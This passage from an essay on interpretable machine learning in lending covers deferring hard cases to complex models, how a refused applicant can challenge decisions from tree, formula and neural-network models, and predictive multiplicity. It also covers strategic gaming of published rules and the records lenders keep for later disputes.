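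These are the accuracies for four of the datasets when the trees could pass on at most 25% of cases:

| Dataset | One tree | Series of trees plus boosted trees | Boosted trees only | Cases passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 93.5% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 15% |
| California house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 21% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% | 20% |
| FICO home-equity credit | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% | 6% |

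On the first three datasets, the mixed system recovers most or all of the accuracy that a single tree loses, and it gives a readable decision in at least 79% of cases. When it passes on about 40% of cases, it comes within two percentage points of the boosted trees on all 25 datasets. The readable part also stays fairly small. Heile and colleagues' bicycle rental example has two trees with 13 leaves in total.

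A refusal by the second tree takes slightly more explanation than a refusal by the first. The second tree applies only to applicants whom the first tree passed on to it, so a complete reason includes the path through both.

The people who get the unreadable model are those whom a simple rule handles badly. Decisions about them are wrong more often, so the applicants with the strongest grounds for suspecting a mistake get no readable reason. Heile and colleagues tested a single tree that could pass on cases. In the FICO data, the error rate was 36.4% for the cases passed on and 25.6% for the rest. For bicycle rentals, the rates were 14.9% and 1.6%.

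The applicants who are passed on are still a minority of those who get a wrong decision. If a lender passed on 6% of 10,000 applicants and had the FICO error rates, about 220 of the 600 passed on would get a wrong decision, compared with about 2,400 of the other 9,400. Most people who got a wrong decision could therefore read the reasons for it.

On these credit data, passing cases on hardly seems worthwhile. Before rounding, the mixed system's accuracy is 0.04 percentage points higher than the single tree's, or four more correct decisions among 10,000 applicants. That gain is far smaller than the variation between test splits, and 600 people would lose the readable reasons for their decisions. If the gain were more than four points, as it is on the wine ratings, the lender would have to weigh the added accuracy against the loss of those reasons.

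A lender that passes on cases can at least tell applicants why their case was passed on, because the path to the leaf is readable. It should also check whom it passes on, since people with short credit histories, for example, could end up with the unreadable model much more often than others. Heile and colleagues also allow a readable final model, either an EBM or another tree. A lender could instead send the difficult cases to a loan officer, who can ask for information that none of the models has.

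## Answering a challenge: one refused loan under three models

The refused applicant has one late payment, a debt ratio of 0.43 and an income of 28,000 on record. The lender's tree, formula and network all lead to a refusal. If one of these values is wrong, correcting it may reverse the refusal under one model but not another.

### Correcting one record at a time

| Correction | Tree | Formula (limit 1.5) | Network (limit 0.50) |
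|---|---|---|---|
| No late payments instead of one | refuse | approve, r = 0.74 | refuse, 0.56 |
| Debt ratio 0.38 instead of 0.43 | approve | approve, r = 1.38 | refuse, 0.53 |
| Income 31,000 instead of 28,000 | approve | refuse, r = 1.54 | refuse, 0.58 |

The single late payment does not change the tree's decision, and an applicant with a copy of the tree can see this before disputing the entry. In the formula, the late payment adds 0.80 points to the score, and without it the score falls far below the limit.

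The lender's record shows 4,300 of debt on 10,000 of available credit, but it could be missing a repayment of 500 that the applicant made before applying. The true debt ratio would then be 0.38, and both readable models would approve the loan. If the letter gives only the ratio, the applicant may not notice the mistake, because few people know their debt ratio. The debt and credit amounts are much easier to check against a bank statement.

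If the true income is 31,000, the applicant passes the tree's last test. The formula doesn't include income, so the reviewer can reject this challenge in one sentence. The applicant could then make a stronger complaint by asking why this lender doesn't assess income, as lenders are expected to do under EU credit law.

With the tree or the formula, a reviewer who has proof of the correct value can recalculate the decision in about a minute. The applicant can do the same calculation at home and should get the same result. The reviewer and the applicant may still disagree about the facts, such as whether the payment was late, but not about which decision the model gives for those facts.

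### What the applicant has to ask of the network

The applicant can't work out the network's answers without its weights, so the lender has to rerun the network. Each of the three corrections on its own leaves the estimated probability of default above 0.50. If the debt ratio and the income are both wrong, correcting them together lowers the probability to 0.48, and the network approves the loan. An applicant who tried the corrections only one at a time might wrongly conclude that errors in the record don't matter.

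An applicant who knows all the true values can avoid this trap by asking for one run on the fully corrected record. The task is harder for an applicant who suspects that something other than a wrong record caused the refusal but doesn't know what. Huang and Grote propose that such applicants choose their own counterfactuals and query the model several times. Kyle Behm, for example, could have asked whether a better personality test result would have led to an interview, and then whether a different race would have. The employer could not have answered with a true but useless statement about needing a doctorate.

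They also argue that applicants should be free to rely on any change that reverses the decision, even if another change is smaller. Suppose a job applicant would have got an interview with one more year of experience, and would also have got one if they were white. The employer can't dismiss the complaint about race by pointing out that the year of experience was the smaller change.

The number of queries has to be limited, because enough answers could reveal the model or other people's data. Applicants then have to decide how to use them, for example by starting with the most plausible suspicion or by spreading them over different kinds of features. Many won't know what to ask. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder but may not have realized that it mattered to the test. Huang and Grote therefore suggest giving applicants a case worker who knows the model, the field and earlier challenges.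 They concede that this would be expensive and present it as one possible remedy.

Even if the lender allows many queries, the applicant must trust it to run the right network and report the results honestly. An independent auditor with a copy of the network could remove that worry. If the lender publishes a decision tree instead, applicants can run as many queries as they like themselves.

### Challenging the rule itself

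The record may be correct and the rule may still be bad. A readable model exposes some faults in a rule better than others.

Anyone can see that the tree's debt limit is 0.40, but the tree doesn't show why it is 0.40 rather than 0.41. An optimal search can justify the limit on the training data, but only against the other limits it allowed. A lender that considered only 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 can't cite its search as evidence against 0.45. *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) listed near-optimal trees while gradually allowing more thresholds for each numerical feature. With only a few thresholds, the list missed many good trees and many of the people about whom the trees disagreed.

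A reader can see a feature that stands in for a protected trait, but not how it affects different groups. Someone who finds a zip code in an American lending rule may suspect that it stands in for race, because many areas are highly segregated, but confirming this takes data on many applicants. RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool in Catalan prisons, is a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, with 43 features. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports that an external audit found a significant difference in its false alarm rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners, which nobody could have read from the weights alone.

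A finished model does not show whether its target was badly chosen. In the best-known case, a health model used patients' costs to represent their needs. People who are ill but receive little care have low costs, so such a model can misclassify them as healthy. Singh and Castillo object to criminal justice tools that predict another arrest, because an arrest is not a conviction and some groups face more arrests than others. Rudin's short list of rules for Broward County also predicts arrests, and people can read every rule without noticing the problem. A lender's target could be a missed payment, a default or a loss of profit, and the same tree could result from any of them.

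Bias in past decisions is just as hard to see. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) describes models that a selective American university trained on its earlier admissions. Such a model predicts whom the university used to admit, which may reflect old disadvantages as well as ability. Earlier research at that university found that removing race from the data made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit. An applicant who checked only that race was absent would have missed this effect. Likewise, a tree trained on loan officers' past approvals would repeat their preferences as clear rules. A strange question in the tree might make someone suspicious, but they would need the old loan files to prove the bias.

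### When equally accurate models disagree

An applicant can also accept the record and the target but object that another model would have approved the loan. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) introduced the term predictive multiplicity for problems in which models perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. The lender's models are an example, because they give the same decision on the original application but different decisions once someone corrects the late payment or the income. To find out how doubtful a refusal is, a lender should therefore compare models on the corrected record.

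Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure disagreement about one person with a conflict ratio:

conflict ratio = min(models that approve, models that refuse) / all models

It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. If 30 of 100 models approve an applicant and 70 refuse, the ratio is 0.30. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead use self-consistency, the chance that two randomly chosen models agree about the person:

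self-consistency = 1 − 2 × approvals × refusals / (n × (n − 1))

where n is the number of models. The same applicant has a self-consistency of 1 − 2 × 30 × 70 / (100 × 99) = 0.58, not much better than the 0.50 of a coin toss.

The most detailed measurements come from data on repeat offending:

| Study | Models compared | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 100 logistic regressions on COMPAS data | The models all agree about one person and split about evenly over another |
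| Singh and Castillo | 78 points-based scores on Catalan prison data | Models conflict for about 30% of people, but two random models agree 91% of the time |
| Cooper and colleagues | 101 random forests on COMPAS data | Self-consistency is below 0.7 for about half of people and near 0.5 for almost a quarter |

The 30% figure may sound worse than it is, because a single conflicting score among the 78 is enough to count. Such figures also depend on how much worse than the best model a model can be and still be included. Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to 10 percentage points less accurate, which a lender might not consider equally good. The random forests are not readable models, but they show how much predictions can change when only the training sample changes.

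Singh and Castillo's scores agreed more often, even though the scores gave the features very different weights. Most conflicts were over people close to the cutoff. The researchers had required every score to count progress in rehabilitation as lowering risk and to have similar error rates across groups. They suggest that these requirements may have ruled out many of the models that would have disagreed.

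For credit, the published figures mostly show how many near-optimal trees exist, not how many applicants those trees disagree about. *Falling Trees* (2026) reports about 12,500 near-optimal trees on the home-equity data and about 29,700 on the COMPAS data. The number depends on the penalty for each leaf and on how far from the best score a tree may be. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) points out that trees that look different may express the same rule, so these counts can be misleading. Even when there are thousands of trees, an applicant whom they all refuse cannot challenge the decision by pointing to one that would have approved the loan.

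Error rates do limit how much models can disagree. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on average agreement. For a large set of models with an average error rate of e, it is approximately:

1 − 2e(1 − e)

Trees misclassify about 29% of borrowers in the home-equity data, so two random trees must agree at least 59% of the time on average. The actual agreement could be anywhere from 59% to 100%, so a lender has to measure it on its own applicants. For the Catalan scores, agreement was well above the minimum.

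### Whether disagreement is a ground for complaint

Frohnapfel and colleagues think a high conflict ratio for a person should count against using the model to assess them. They rely on the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document accuracy "for specific persons" as well as overall. They recommend that providers give the companies using a system a way to calculate the conflict ratio for everyone it assesses, though they accept that this goes beyond what the Act currently requires of those companies. The Act doesn't mention predictive multiplicity, so a court could read "specific persons" more narrowly.

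The complaint is stronger when the disagreement affects a protected group. Upturn's *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that an American lender can hardly call a model "necessary" if the lender could have found, with reasonable effort, an equally accurate one that would harm the group less. Upturn wants the law to require such a search. An applicant making this argument needs group outcomes for both models, because a disagreement over one loan would not be enough.

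Disagreement between models arguably wrongs nobody by itself. Different loan officers would also have decided some applications differently, and no applicant has a right to the most generous officer. A refused applicant can try another lender. But this argument is much weaker if most lenders buy their scores from the same agency, because one arbitrary choice could then exclude a person from credit almost everywhere.

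Singh and Castillo would decide in the person's favor, by giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. They call this a built-in appeal, since nobody has to request it. On people released in 2019, it reduced false alarms from 43.0% to 27.8% compared with their ordinary scoring model, while balanced accuracy rose slightly, from 70.0% to 70.6%. But the share of repeat offenders it missed rose from 17.0% to 31.1%. A lender that approved everyone whom at least one good model approves would similarly make fewer wrong refusals and more bad loans. Singh and Castillo defend the policy for punitive decisions, where the individual is harmed by an overestimate of risk. The argument doesn't transfer easily to lending, because a loan is not a punishment and a borrower who can't repay is also harmed.

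Another response is to make the models agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) take the two models that disagree most and find the cases where they differ. They check which model is worse on those cases in the validation data, correct its predictions, and repeat. In their tests, this greatly reduced disagreement and kept accuracy competitive. The lender can then train one readable model to imitate the corrected models.

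One optional step in Haghighat and colleagues' method is harder to defend to an applicant. When nearly all the models are confidently wrong about a past case, the program treats the case as an outlier and reverses its recorded outcome in the training data. In lending, that could mean recording people who unexpectedly repaid their loans as defaulters. An applicant in similar circumstances would then lose some of the best evidence in their favor. Haghighat and colleagues say the reconciled predictions are harder to challenge than those of any single model, but this helps applicants only if the predictions are also more often right.

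When good models give different decisions on the same application, that is a better reason to review a refusal than to reverse it, because the available features aren't enough to decide the case. The reviewer should look for information that the models lack.

### Gaming, trade secrets and deferential reviewers

Publishing a rule lets people adapt to it. The applicant could repay 300, which would lower the debt ratio from 0.43 to 0.40 and meet the tree's rule. Raising the credit limit from 10,000 to 10,750 would lower the ratio by the same amount without reducing the debt. Lipton gives higher credit limits as an example of how borrowers can manipulate real credit scores. Huang and Grote add that privileged people find such adjustments easier, so gaming could increase inequality over time. They argue this from earlier work and don't measure how often it happens.

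Keeping the model secret offers limited protection if the lender must explain its refusals. A counterfactual explanation would reveal that the network would approve the applicant at a debt ratio of 0.36, and the applicant could then request a credit limit of 12,000. A better defense is to choose features that people can improve only by becoming safer borrowers, such as debt relative to income.

Trade secrets are harder to protect with a small model. Someone who knows that the tree uses the debt ratio can find the limit to the nearest 0.01 with seven queries, because each query can halve the remaining range. About twenty queries would reveal the entire tree, and several applicants could share them, so a limit on queries per person would not prevent this. The lender has to decide whether the rule is valuable enough to hide, given that competitors would still lack its customer records.

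The third drawback is that a reviewer may trust the model too much. Lee and colleagues tested how much scores influence experts in a field experiment with 19,545 college applications. They built two models that were similarly accurate but placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, and randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers saw. A more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. But these officers also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university had told them to treat the score as a rough signal. A loan reviewer with three numbers and a finished calculation has much less reason to disagree with the model.

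Other studies that Lee and colleagues summarize had mixed results. Child welfare workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. In another experiment, people supervising an algorithm intervened least often on its least accurate recommendations. After a bail reform in Kentucky, judges replaced the recommended default with harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones, so overriding a model doesn't always improve decisions.

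These results concern scores in general and don't show whether people defer more to a simple model than to a complex one. The closest evidence is the apartment-price experiment, in which people who could see a linear model's coefficients were worse at correcting its large mistakes.

### Records that make a later challenge possible

A challenge may arrive months after the refusal, when the lender has already replaced the model or updated the applicant's file. The lender should save the following at the time of the decision:

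| Possible complaint | What to keep |
|---|---|
| A recorded value is wrong | Every value used, its source and date, and the amounts behind calculated features such as the debt ratio |
| The lender misapplied the model | The exact version of the model, the result and the tree path or formula score |
| A threshold is arbitrary | The thresholds the search allowed, the size penalty, and the accuracy of the alternatives |
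| The model harms a protected group | Approval and error rates by group, where the law allows the lender to collect them |
| The target or training data is bad | The definition of default, the period covered, and who made the past decisions |
| Another good model would have approved | The other models, their accuracy and the applicant's conflict ratio |
| The review was unfair | The applicant's evidence, the result of each rerun and the reviewer's written reasons |

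The conflict ratio takes some care to calculate. Frohnapfel and colleagues tested several methods on artificial data in which half the cases were truly undecidable. Even 10,000 models trained on the same data missed much of the disagreement. Training 200 models on different random samples of the data came much closer to the true ratios. A lender using small trees could repeat this training every time it updates its model.

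A lender that uses a neural network also has to keep the old weights and the software that ran them. If it has only a retrained network, it can tell the applicant what the new model would decide, but it cannot find out whether a corrected record would have changed the original refusal.
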